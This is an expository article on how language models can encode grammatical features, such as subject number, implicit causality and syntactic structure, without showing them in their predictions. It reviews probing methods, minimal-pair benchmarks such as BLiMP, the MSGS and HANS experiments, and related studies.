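# Linguistic knowledge that language models encode but do not show in their output

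## How a language model can encode a rule and not follow it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in text. Nobody programs grammar into it. The network's parameters start as random numbers, and a training algorithm adjusts them a little after each error the network makes in predicting words in a very large body of text. Models trained this way write largely grammatical sentences. Since the mid-2010s, linguists and computer scientists have tried to work out which rules the models have learned.

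Researchers can look for a language model's linguistic knowledge in its output, meaning the probabilities it assigns and the text it produces, or in the intermediate numbers it computes along the way. The two do not always agree. For example, a researcher may be able to recover from the intermediate numbers that a subject is plural, even though the model gives the higher probability to a singular verb. Davis and van Schijndel suggested in 2021, without settling the matter, that some linguistic knowledge may never surface in a model's behaviour. But such a disagreement can have several causes, including faulty measurement, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models and the measurements work.

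### From a sentence to a prediction

In a sentence that begins *The keys to the cabinet*, the next word should be *are*, because an English verb agrees with its subject, here the plural *keys*. The nearest noun, however, is the singular *cabinet*. Linguists call an intervening noun like *cabinet* an attractor. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that attractors make the test harder to pass by accident, because a shortcut that matches the verb to the closest noun gives the wrong answer.

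A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a starting list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The standard version of BERT, a much-studied model from Google, has twelve layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes a weight for every other token available to it and adds in a weighted combination of their numbers. This is how the plurality of *keys* can reach the position of *cabinet*, where the model has to predict the verb.

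After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. This matrix is the readout, also called the unembedding, and it has one row of numbers per word. In the notation of *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), the scores are the unembedding matrix times the last hidden state, plus a constant for each word. For the word *are* that comes to

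score(*are*) = w(*are*) · h + b(*are*)

where h is the hidden state, w(*are*) is the row for *are*, b(*are*) is the constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. A final step converts all the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a comparison between two words, most of that final step cancels out:

log [p(*are*) / p(*is*)] = (w(*are*) − w(*is*)) · h + b(*are*) − b(*is*)

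So only one direction in the hidden state affects the choice between *are* and *is* at this last step. If the model encodes whether the subject is singular or plural along one of the hundreds of other directions, a classifier can read that information, but it doesn't affect the verb. *What do your logits know?* (2026) sums up years of earlier work by noting that hidden states hold more information than the next-word predictions do.

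GPT-2, Pythia and Llama are left-to-right models, in which a hidden state draws only on its own token and the tokens before it. BERT and RoBERTa (Facebook's retrained version of BERT) are masked models, trained to fill in randomly blanked-out words using the words on both sides. In *the keys to the cabinet*, the hidden state at *keys* can contain information about *cabinet* in a masked model but not in a left-to-right one. A left-to-right model also gives every sentence a string probability, the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A masked model doesn't provide this product, so researchers either approximate it by blanking the words in turn or blank only the word of interest. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the second method with BERT. In *The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies*, the model succeeds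 if it gives *goes* a higher probability than *go*.

### Testing the output with minimal pairs

A sentence's probability alone is a poor measure of whether it is grammatical, because long sentences and rare words both lower it. Researchers therefore compare a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that differs in one small respect. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The two sentences have nearly the same length and vocabulary, so these factors have little effect on the comparison. The test also doesn't require training anything or asking the model a question.

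Warstadt and colleagues built the best-known collection of such pairs, *BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 categories such as subject-verb agreement. Linguists wrote grammar templates, a program filled them with words, and human judges checked the labels. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, so random guessing would score about 50%. Millière reports 81.5% for GPT-2 and an estimated 88.6% for an individual human.

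Templates are both a strength and a weakness of this method. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, argues that tests built from linguistic theory can rule out the shortcuts that undermine ordinary benchmarks, such as treating any sentence with a negation as a contradiction. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. A low score may therefore be due as much to the odd sentences as to the rule being tested.

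### Testing the hidden states with probes

A probe is a small classifier. To build one for subject number, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the hidden states from one layer, labels each as singular or plural, and trains the classifier to predict the label. The researcher then tests the probe on hidden states not used in training. The model does not change. Lasri and colleagues used the simplest common form, in which the probability of "singular" is σ(θ · h + b). Here h is the hidden state, θ is a direction the probe learns, b is a learned offset, and σ converts the result into a number between zero and one.

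However, a probe with enough capacity and enough labelled examples can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on, 45 tags in all) from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

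| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the bigger one does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its score of 97.3 is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang had probes predict which word each word depends on in a parse, the one-hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the control task than on the real one.

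An untrained network is another useful baseline. Hewitt and Liang put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, and a linear probe on it tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Accuracy alone therefore gives little evidence that the trained layer learned anything about parts of speech. The two differ more in selectivity, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the random network relied more on word identity.

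Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), criticise control tasks for not being much like natural language. They point out that *love* can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best possible solution to the task is pure memorisation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Belinkov and colleagues dealt with whole sentences by giving each one a fixed random vector, training the same probe on those vectors, and lowering the real score when the random one beat chance. With their formula, a probe that scores 0.9 on the model and 0.6 on random vectors gets 0.72.

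A probe can read the wrong information from the hidden state. If subjects and nearby nouns usually agree in number in the training sentences, a probe for subject number can do well by reading the number of the nearby noun. The remedy is to test the probe on sentences where the cue does not match the property. For agreement, these are sentences with attractors, which are nearby nouns that differ in number from the subject.

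### Encoded, used and expressed

A property is *encoded* if a probe that passes suitable controls can recover it from the hidden states. The linear probe above meets this standard for parts of speech in ELMo. A property is *used* if changing the encoded information changes the model's predictions. It is *expressed* if it shows in the model's own probabilities, text or answers, as when BERT gives *goes* a higher probability than *go* after *The boy that holds the keys*.

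Use is the hardest of these to establish, because it takes an intervention. Lasri and colleagues trained a linear probe for number on BERT's hidden states and then removed the direction it had found:

h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

Researchers trained a linear probe to find grammatical number in BERT's hidden states, removed the direction it found, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. They then ran the rest of the network on the altered states. BERT's accuracy on verb agreement fell where the information was also missing from the later layers. Removing directions learned from verbs had little effect when applied to nouns, and vice versa, because BERT encodes number differently for the two kinds of word. Relying on probes alone is therefore risky, since a probe can find a direction that encodes number but has no effect on the prediction being studied.

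A model can also encode a property but hardly use it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet removing the depth directions did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced it by about 97 percentage points. But when the researchers intervened inside the attention computation instead, they found that the depth directions help determine where attention goes. A property that appears unused under one intervention may therefore still be used in a way that intervention does not detect.

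Larger models give similar results. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the category above a concept was often readable from the hidden states of Qwen3 14B, but the directions that carried it only weakly affected the model's word predictions. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, pushed hidden states along the directions that probes had found in Pythia models of six sizes at eight stages of training. The probes were almost perfect throughout, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, the push had no more effect than a push in a random direction. This evidence is limited, because a direction that works for reading a property may not work for changing it, and Xun tried only a simple push at a single layer.

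A model's final layer can still contain information about the right answer when the model outputs a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case with about 50 candidate answers. On trials where the model had output a wrong candidate, a linear probe on its final-layer states recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing.

### Four explanations of a gap

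If a probe recovers the plural subject of *The keys to the cabinet* but the model still favours *is* over *are*, there are four possible explanations.

The probe may have learned the task from its labels or picked up a cue that correlates with the subject's number. If so, the model never encoded the number itself, and there is no gap between what it encodes and what it outputs. Controls, untrained baselines and sentences with attractors can help test for this.

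A model can also encode grammatical number without using it in its prediction. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy that show how easily this can happen. They trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the hidden states. The right way to test whether a model uses the information is to remove it and check whether the output changes. A model that doesn't use the information may start to later in training, because the ability to use encoded information in predictions also develops during training.

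The third possibility is suppression, in which the model uses the subject's number but another learned process outweighs its effect on the output. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plural subject adds 2 to the log ratio of *are* to *is*, and a nearby singular noun subtracts 3. The total is −1, so *are* gets about 27% of the probability that the two words share. Without the singular noun's effect, it would get 88%. Someone who checks only which verb is more probable would conclude that the model has no agreement rule. If suppression is the explanation, removing the number information should make the model's errors worse. Weakening the competing process, by changing the sentence or by fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen dataset), should make the model produce the correct verb. Disuse predicts that removing the information will change nothing, so the removal test can separate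 the two explanations in practice.

Finally, the behavioural test may be a poor measure of what a model knows. In a dispute Millière recounts, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled agreement in deeply nested sentences better than models did. But the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen first gave the model Chinchilla a few example sentences, it outperformed the human participants even in the hardest conditions. A bad test can also overstate a model's knowledge, when a shortcut happens to produce the right answers.

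Dormant knowledge is knowledge that a model encodes but does not express under the conditions tested, and that it can express when conditions change. Suppression is one way knowledge becomes dormant. Knowledge is not dormant if the probe was wrong to detect it, but it may be dormant if the model encodes it without using it, since further training might connect it to the output.

### Competence and performance

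In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the grammar of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual speech, where memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue interfere. For example, a tired speaker might say *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* despite knowing that the verb should agree with *keys*.

Some researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance directly to models. In *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Waldis, Perlitz et al. trained linear probes on 59 models, using 208 datasets, and treated the probes' scores as an approximation of linguistic competence. They argue that asking a model questions also tests whether it can follow instructions. Similarly, He et al. count what a probe finds as competence, and both string probabilities and answers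 to questions as performance.

The analogy with people partly holds, since a model can also give a wrong answer despite having the relevant knowledge, and a better-designed test sometimes brings that knowledge out. Equating competence with probe scores is harder to defend. Competence in Chomsky's sense is the knowledge that speakers draw on when they speak, and a probe does not test whether a model uses the information the probe detects. Judged by probe scores, the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues would get credit for tracking depth, even though removing the depth directions left their accuracy intact. Millière treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use, which seems the safer reading.

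Researchers also disagree about what would count as a performance error in a model. Human lapses are often temporary, but a model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities for the same sentence every time, so its mistakes are not lapses of that sort. Millière doubts that a badly matched test amounts to a performance limit in the generative linguists' sense either, and proposes two closer analogues. In one, an intervention shows that the model has represented a grammatical feature wrongly. In the other, several circuits, meaning parts of the network that carry out particular computations, compete for control of the output. On this view, some of a model's errors could be excused as linguists excuse human slips. Millière borrows the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of not excusing them, and so expecting near-perfect scores from a machine while overlooking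 people's mistakes.

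## RoBERTa and the gap between encoding a feature and preferring it

In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa learns to represent linguistic features from fairly little text, but needs far more before it prefers them to superficial ones, such as whether a sentence is in title case. Their experiments did much to shape the idea that linguistic knowledge forms inside a model well before it shows in behaviour. However, they measured both representation and behaviour by fine-tuning, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a model encodes but does not express.

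### Two rules that fit the same examples

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. If every sentence labelled 1 in a training set has an adjective and contains the word *the*, a classifier can get all the labels right by tracking either property. Which one it learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favour some rules over others that fit equally well. Pretraining on text can change this bias.

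To measure it, Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS (pronounced "messages"). Its four linguistic features are whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, whether its main verb ends in *-ing*, and whether it contains the control construction. *Sue is eager to sleep* is an example of control, because *eager* describes Sue. *Sue is likely to sleep* has the same word order but is not control, because *likely* describes the whole event. The five surface features, which a program could check without analyzing grammar, are whether the sentence starts with *the*, whether it contains *the*, whether *the* comes before *a*, whether the sentence exceeds a certain length, and whether it is in title case.

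Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks. There are also nine control tasks, one per feature, in which only that feature predicts the label.

Take the task that pairs *-ing* on the main verb with *the* before *a*. These sentences are made up, but follow the dataset's pattern:

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in *-ing* | *the* before *a* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
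| Training | The man was complaining that a boy broke some vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | A man complained that the boy was breaking some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | A claim that the boy broke some vase was upsetting Sue. | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | The claim that a boy was breaking some vase upset Sue. | no | yes | 0 |

During fine-tuning, the two features always agree, so the classifier can use either one to predict the labels. In the test, they always disagree, and the labels match the grammatical feature. A classifier that learned to use main verbs gets both test sentences right, while one that learned to use *the* and *a* gets both wrong.

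The test sentences also have a different structure from the training sentences, so a classifier might learn a third rule, such as "the first verb ends in *-ing*". That rule works on both training sentences above and fails on both test sentences, so it would look just like a preference for *the* before *a*. The dataset therefore includes extra sentences that have the new structure but keep the two features in agreement. *The claim that a boy broke some vase was upsetting Sue* gets a 1 under either intended rule but a 0 under the first-verb rule.

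The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's answers and the test labels:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct 1s and 0s, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong 1s and 0s. The score is 1 if the classifier always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it favours neither. With 50 test sentences of each label, a classifier that gets 40 of each right scores (1,600 − 100) / 2,500, or 0.6.

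The training data was consistent with the surface rule, so a score of −1 indicates a preference for that rule rather than a mistake in the ordinary sense. The score does not measure whether the model could have followed the other rule.

### How much text the preference takes

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They kept the three best models at each size and added the public RoBERTa-base, trained on an estimated 30 billion words, for a total of 13 models. They fine-tuned each model on the nine control tasks and on four versions of each of the 20 ambiguous tasks, at three learning rates, which makes 267 runs per model and 3,471 in total.

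The four versions differ in how much help the classifier gets. One is fully ambiguous. In the others, the researchers replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with ones in which the two features disagree and the label follows the linguistic one. They call this inoculation. It makes it possible to compare models that all follow the surface feature after fully ambiguous training, since a model that switches to the linguistic feature after 30 examples has a weaker surface bias than one that needs 100.

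Most models did almost perfectly on most of the control tasks, but those trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the control construction. The researchers excluded an ambiguous run if the same model, at the same learning rate, scored below 0.7 (about 85% correct, if errors are evenly spread) on the control task for either feature. Without this filter, a model that couldn't detect adjectives would have counted as preferring to ignore them.

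| Words of pretraining | Inoculation at which linguistic rules began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | switch not complete even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already partway through the switch with none |

Only RoBERTa-base favoured linguistic rules with any consistency on fully ambiguous data, and even it often followed the surface feature. Its results were most striking on the tasks where the presence of the word *the* predicted every training label. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually learned the grammatical rule instead.

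Whether models followed the grammar depended heavily on the competing surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length and followed the grammar even with no inoculation, but title case was a very strong competitor. When it was paired with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 informative examples to settle on the verbs, and the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models needed 100. *More Room for Language* (2024), which later ran MSGS 20 times for each pair of features, found that length was generally the hardest surface feature for models to detect, which may explain why it competed so weakly. A model's preference for grammar is therefore always relative to some alternative, and the same model can show it with one surface feature but not another.

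The table's comparison of RoBERTa-base with the billion-word models also doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training text. A different team trained RoBERTa-base, and its training data included news and web pages.

### Testing the usual summary

A feature counts as encoded here only if a probe can detect it in an unchanged model. Passing a control task does not show this, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can teach it a distinction it did not already encode. All 13 models had some pretraining, so there is also no untrained network to show how much a model could learn from fine-tuning alone.

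In the task on irregular verbs, the test verbs never appear in the fine-tuning data. A classifier that has learned from other verbs to answer 1 can extend this to *slept* only if pretraining already taught the model that *slept* belongs with them. Success on this task is therefore good evidence that the knowledge came from pretraining. The evidence is weaker for *-ing* verbs, because the same verbs can appear in both the training and test data, and only the sentence structures are new.

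The "behaviour" in the MSGS experiments is also the set of labels that a fine-tuned classifier assigns, not the model's own output. The experiments did not test whether the model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability. Some of the same researchers did test this in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), which measured the same 12 models, RoBERTa-base and three untrained networks in four ways.

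They trained probes on the frozen hidden states for ten tasks, including parts of speech and the links between words in a parse. On the syntactic tasks, the models reached about 90% of the attainable improvement with around 10 million words of pretraining. They then scored the models on BLiMP by the probabilities they assigned to sentences. Almost all the improvement on agreement came between 1 million and 10 million words, and with 100 million words the overall score was within nine points of the human score. More data added only six points. The curves for the probes and for BLiMP both rose steeply between 1 million and 10 million words and flattened by 100 million.

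Performance lagged when models were fine-tuned on five language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, such as answering yes/no questions about a passage. On most of these tasks, it rose fastest beyond a billion words of pretraining text and was still climbing at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues think common-sense knowledge may explain much of the delay. They offer the MSGS result as another possible explanation, since a model may encode a feature without being able to apply it to a new task.

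*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) lists BLiMP scores for this family of RoBERTa models of 59% with 1 million words of training data, 73% with 10 million and 80% with 100 million. The 100-million-word models therefore choose the grammatical sentence four times out of five. Yet when the same models are fine-tuned on ambiguous labels, they mostly sort sentences by capital letters and the position of *the*. They express much of their grammatical knowledge in their own predictions but fail to carry it over to a new task.

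This doesn't rule out a shorter delay between encoding and expression. The models are a factor of ten apart in training data, so a rule that probes could detect at 3 million words and that affected the output at 6 million would appear to do both at once. The probe tasks and BLiMP also don't test exactly the same rules. Checkpoints saved during a single training run can give better evidence of a delay, as in the work on agreement in Pythia.

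There is also some evidence of a gap at larger scales. Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, used a probe that reconstructs parse trees from hidden states. It recovered about 56% of the links between words for models trained on 1 million words, 68–70% for the 100-million-word models and 71–77% for the billion-word models. But on tests of the models' own predictions, one 100-million-word model had a higher average score than all three billion-word models, so encoding more syntax did not reliably lead to better predictions. The researchers had to make RoBERTa predict from left to right, which it was not trained to do, and this may explain some of the unevenness.

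The experiments support only the part of the usual summary that concerns learning new tasks. Fine-tuning can bring out a linguistic feature in a model, but the model may not rely on that feature if an easier cue predicts the same labels. More pretraining makes it more likely to rely on the feature. The experiments don't show that a model has grammatical knowledge long before that knowledge affects the words it predicts.

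It is less clear what changes in the model when its preference changes. Warstadt and colleagues describe it as learning which features matter. A simpler possibility is that pretraining makes linguistic features easier to extract, and that fine-tuning leads the model to rely on whichever feature is easiest to extract. Experiments by Lovering and colleagues, as summarised in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), suggest this. The amount of fine-tuning data a model needs before it relies on the relevant feature is related to how easily that feature can be extracted compared with the misleading one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained with rewards instead of labels.

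Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in the RoBERTa models. They measured how many bits it takes to transmit a task's labels to someone who already has the hidden states, a number that should fall as a feature becomes easier to extract. They expected it to keep falling well after ordinary probe accuracy had levelled off, but the two curves looked much the same. They warn that their measure mostly reflected probe accuracy, so it may have missed a real change in how accessible the features were.

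### MSGS in the BabyLM challenge

In 2023, the BabyLM challenge reused MSGS. Teams competed to train good language models on no more text than a child hears, with a limit of either 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers kept MSGS hidden until two weeks before the results were due, so that the scores would not reward models tuned too closely to the tests already announced, BLiMP and a set of language-understanding tasks. They used five of the control tasks and six of the ambiguous ones, which paired three linguistic features with two surface features. For comparison, they also tested two models pretrained on far more text than the rules allowed.

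| Model | Pretraining text | Average on six ambiguous tasks | *-ing* main verb against *the* before *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | −0.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | −0.37 | −0.94 |
| OPT-125M (baseline) | 100 million words | −0.39 | −0.99 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 | 0.30 |

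The challenge's main results table gives higher MSGS scores, such as 0.26 for Llama 2 and 0.47 for the larger ELC-BERT. Those figures seem to include the control tasks in the average, and a high score on a control task only means that the model can detect a feature. Models can score very differently on control and ambiguous tasks. The small models in *Mini Minds* (2023) scored above 0.9 on every control task except the one on the control construction, and lower on the ambiguous tasks.

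Most of the competing models preferred surface features, in line with the 2020 results. But the table fits poorly with the idea that a preference for grammar simply comes from training on more text. Llama 2 was trained on thousands of times more text than ELC-BERT, yet on the task described above it sorted sentences almost entirely by the order of *the* and *a*, while ELC-BERT sorted them almost entirely by the main verb.

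ELC-BERT's design may be part of the explanation. Each of its layers receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, and the model builds on an architecture tuned for small datasets. It was also trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times, so it processed about as many training samples as the original BERT. In the 2020 experiments, models trained on more text generally had a stronger preference for grammar, but ELC-BERT raises the possibility that the amount of training matters as much as the amount of different text.

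RoBERTa-base's low score is a reason for caution about the benchmark itself. In 2020 it was the only model with a linguistic bias, and that bias usually held against the competing feature *contains "the"*. In the BabyLM runs, it scored −0.95 when the same feature was paired with the main verb. The BabyLM organisers had left out sentence length (the weakest competing feature), removed sentences with rare words, and used their own fine-tuning settings. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and a single average can depend heavily on which tasks it includes.

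Looking back in 2026, Bazin and colleagues conclude that models can hardly acquire a bias towards linguistic rules from fewer than 100 million words. They also point out that MSGS doesn't really test whether a model has learned a particular construction. Later rounds of the challenge dropped MSGS.

### BERT and word overlap

An earlier result shows the same problem in natural language inference, a task that people care about for its own sake. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. BERT does this well after fine-tuning on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by paid workers. But McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were relying on shortcuts. The simplest was to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. They built a test set, HANS, with many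 sentence pairs for which the shortcuts give the wrong answer, and BERT did very poorly on it. It would accept that *The actor saw the lawyer* follows from *The lawyer saw the actor*.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) considered two explanations in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that BERT lacks the syntactic information it needs. The missed connection hypothesis is that BERT extracts this information but does not apply it, because MNLI has so few examples in which syntax matters.

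The explanations predict different results from adding a few examples to the fine-tuning data. If BERT already has the syntax, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. If it doesn't, it will need many examples of each construction.

The most effective additions came from swapping subject and object. A program turned *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* into *16 El Grecos contain this small collection* and labelled the pair "does not follow". Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the 297,000 in MNLI. The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs whose two sentences share their words, where guessing would score 0.5.

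| HANS pairs with full word overlap | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "does not follow" pairs | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| – with a relative clause | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| – with a prepositional phrase | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| – with a passive | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| "Follows" pairs | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

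Accuracy on MNLI itself stayed at 0.84. Adding shuffled sentences with random labels did not help, so disrupting the overlap cue alone was not enough. The gain on relative clauses is the best evidence for a missed connection, since none of the additions were designed to teach them. *The actors called the banker who the tourists saw* does not mean that the banker called the tourists, and BERT's accuracy on such pairs rose from a third to more than four fifths.

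The last row of the table shows that part of the improvement comes from the model answering "does not follow" more often. When the swapped pairs, which resemble the additions, are left out, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.66 on the remaining "does not follow" pairs but fell from 0.96 to 0.77 on the "follows" pairs. The average of the two rose from 0.63 to about 0.72, so the model did get better at telling the cases apart, but by much less than the rise from 0.28 to 0.73 suggests.

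BERT did not improve on passives. With the largest addition, it still got only 13% of the "does not follow" passives right, and its accuracy on the "follows" passives fell from 1.00 to 0.67. It mostly accepted that *The senators helped the managers* follows from *The senators were helped by the managers*, and had started to reject some correct conversions from passive to active. A reader who takes the first noun to be the one who acts would make both errors. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not have given it a strong representation of passives, so both hypotheses could be right, each for different constructions.

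A missed connection is a case of disuse, but the HANS and MSGS results would also fit suppression. Neither team tried to distinguish the two by removing the syntactic information from the fine-tuned models. In both studies, the syntactic information competes with a surface cue that fine-tuning happened to reward, whereas in Spanish and Italian, another rule of the language can hide a model's knowledge of a linguistic pattern.

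## Implicit causality that shapes pronouns but not relative clauses

In *Lavender frightened Kate because she…*, most English speakers take *she* to be Lavender. In *Lavender admired Kate because she…*, they take it to be Kate. Only the verb differs, and the grammar allows either reading in both sentences. Linguists call this tendency implicit causality. Subject-biased verbs like *frighten* lead readers to expect that the subject caused the event, while object-biased verbs like *admire* lead them to expect that the object did.

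Ferstl and colleagues measured the bias for 305 verbs by asking people to continue fragments such as *Kate accused Bill because…*. They scored each verb from 100, if every usable continuation was about the subject, to −100, if every one was about the object. *Amused* scored 67 and *applauded* scored −84.

Linguists still disagree about where the bias comes from. According to *Interference of Implicit Causality in Relative Clause Processing*, some attribute it to the meaning of the verb, which leaves a slot for an explanation, and others to speakers' knowledge of the world. If the bias is part of the language, a model trained only on text should be able to learn it.

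### The same bias in human syntax

Implicit causality also affects how people parse sentences, as Rohde, Levy and Kehler (2011) showed in *Anticipating Explanations in Relative Clause Processing*. In one of their fragments, *John detests the children of the musician who…*, the relative clause that begins with *who* can describe the children (high attachment) or the musician (low attachment). English speakers usually prefer low attachment. But *detests*, unlike *babysits*, makes readers expect a reason. That reason is probably something about the children, and a relative clause such as *who are arrogant and rude* can supply it.

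Rohde and colleagues had 52 students complete 21 pairs of fragments like these. High attachments made up 50.6% of the clear cases after implicit causality verbs, compared with 36.5% after the other verbs. The relative clause gave a reason for the event 63.9% of the time after implicit causality verbs and 11.0% of the time after the others.

In a second experiment, people pressed a button to reveal sentences piece by piece. After *the children of the musician who*, the word *are* signals high attachment and *is* signals low attachment. On the next word, readers were about 44 milliseconds faster with high attachment than with low after verbs like *detests*, but about 39 milliseconds slower after verbs like *babysits*. They had not yet seen whether the clause would give a reason, so the verb must have changed what they expected.

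### What the 2020 models did

Davis and van Schijndel (2020) tested both effects in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*. They trained 25 LSTMs on 103 million words of Wikipedia. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The study compared the LSTMs with two left-to-right models that use attention, TransformerXL and GPT-2 XL. TransformerXL was trained on the same text, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, was trained on about ten times as much.

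For pronouns, they combined 246 of Ferstl's verbs with pairs of nouns such as *king* and *queen* to make 6,888 sentences in which the two people differ in gender. After *the man accused the woman because*, the pronoun *she* can only refer to the woman. They measured each pronoun's surprisal, −log p(word | preceding words), which is lower when the model gives the word a higher probability. An object-biased verb should lower the surprisal of the pronoun that matches the object.

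This doesn't work if both people have the same gender. In *The mother amused the girl because she*, the surprisal of *she* doesn't show which of them *she* refers to. For another 6,888 sentences of this kind, the researchers compared hidden states (lists of numbers) instead. At each layer, they correlated the hidden state at *she* with those at *mother* and *girl*. If a layer encodes the same bias that people have, the hidden state at *she* should be more similar to the one at *mother* after *amused* and to the one at *girl* after *applauded*.

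They tested relative clauses with materials from Rohde and colleagues. For 112 fragments, they took the model's 100 most probable next words and calculated what share of the verbs' total probability went to singular verbs. In 192 longer sentences, such as *the man admired the agent of the rockers who was/were*, they measured the surprisal of *was* and *were*. They also compared the hidden states at *who* and at the verb with those at each noun.

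| Effect of the main verb | LSTMs | TransformerXL | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pronoun predictions | none reliable | only for pronouns matching the subject | for subject and object pronouns |
| On hidden states at the pronoun | none | more similar to the object after object-biased verbs (layers 12–18) | more similar to the subject after subject-biased verbs (layers 15–47) |
| On predictions of *was* or *were* | none | none reliable | none reliable |
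| On hidden states at *who* | none | more similar to the higher noun after object-biased verbs | more similar to the higher noun after object-biased verbs |
| Sentences where high attachment was favoured, object-biased verbs / others | 0% / 0% | 25% / 27% | 23% / 9% |

Davis and van Schijndel concluded that the two attention-based models encoded implicit causality, but that it affected only how they handled pronouns. The evidence for this conclusion is uneven.

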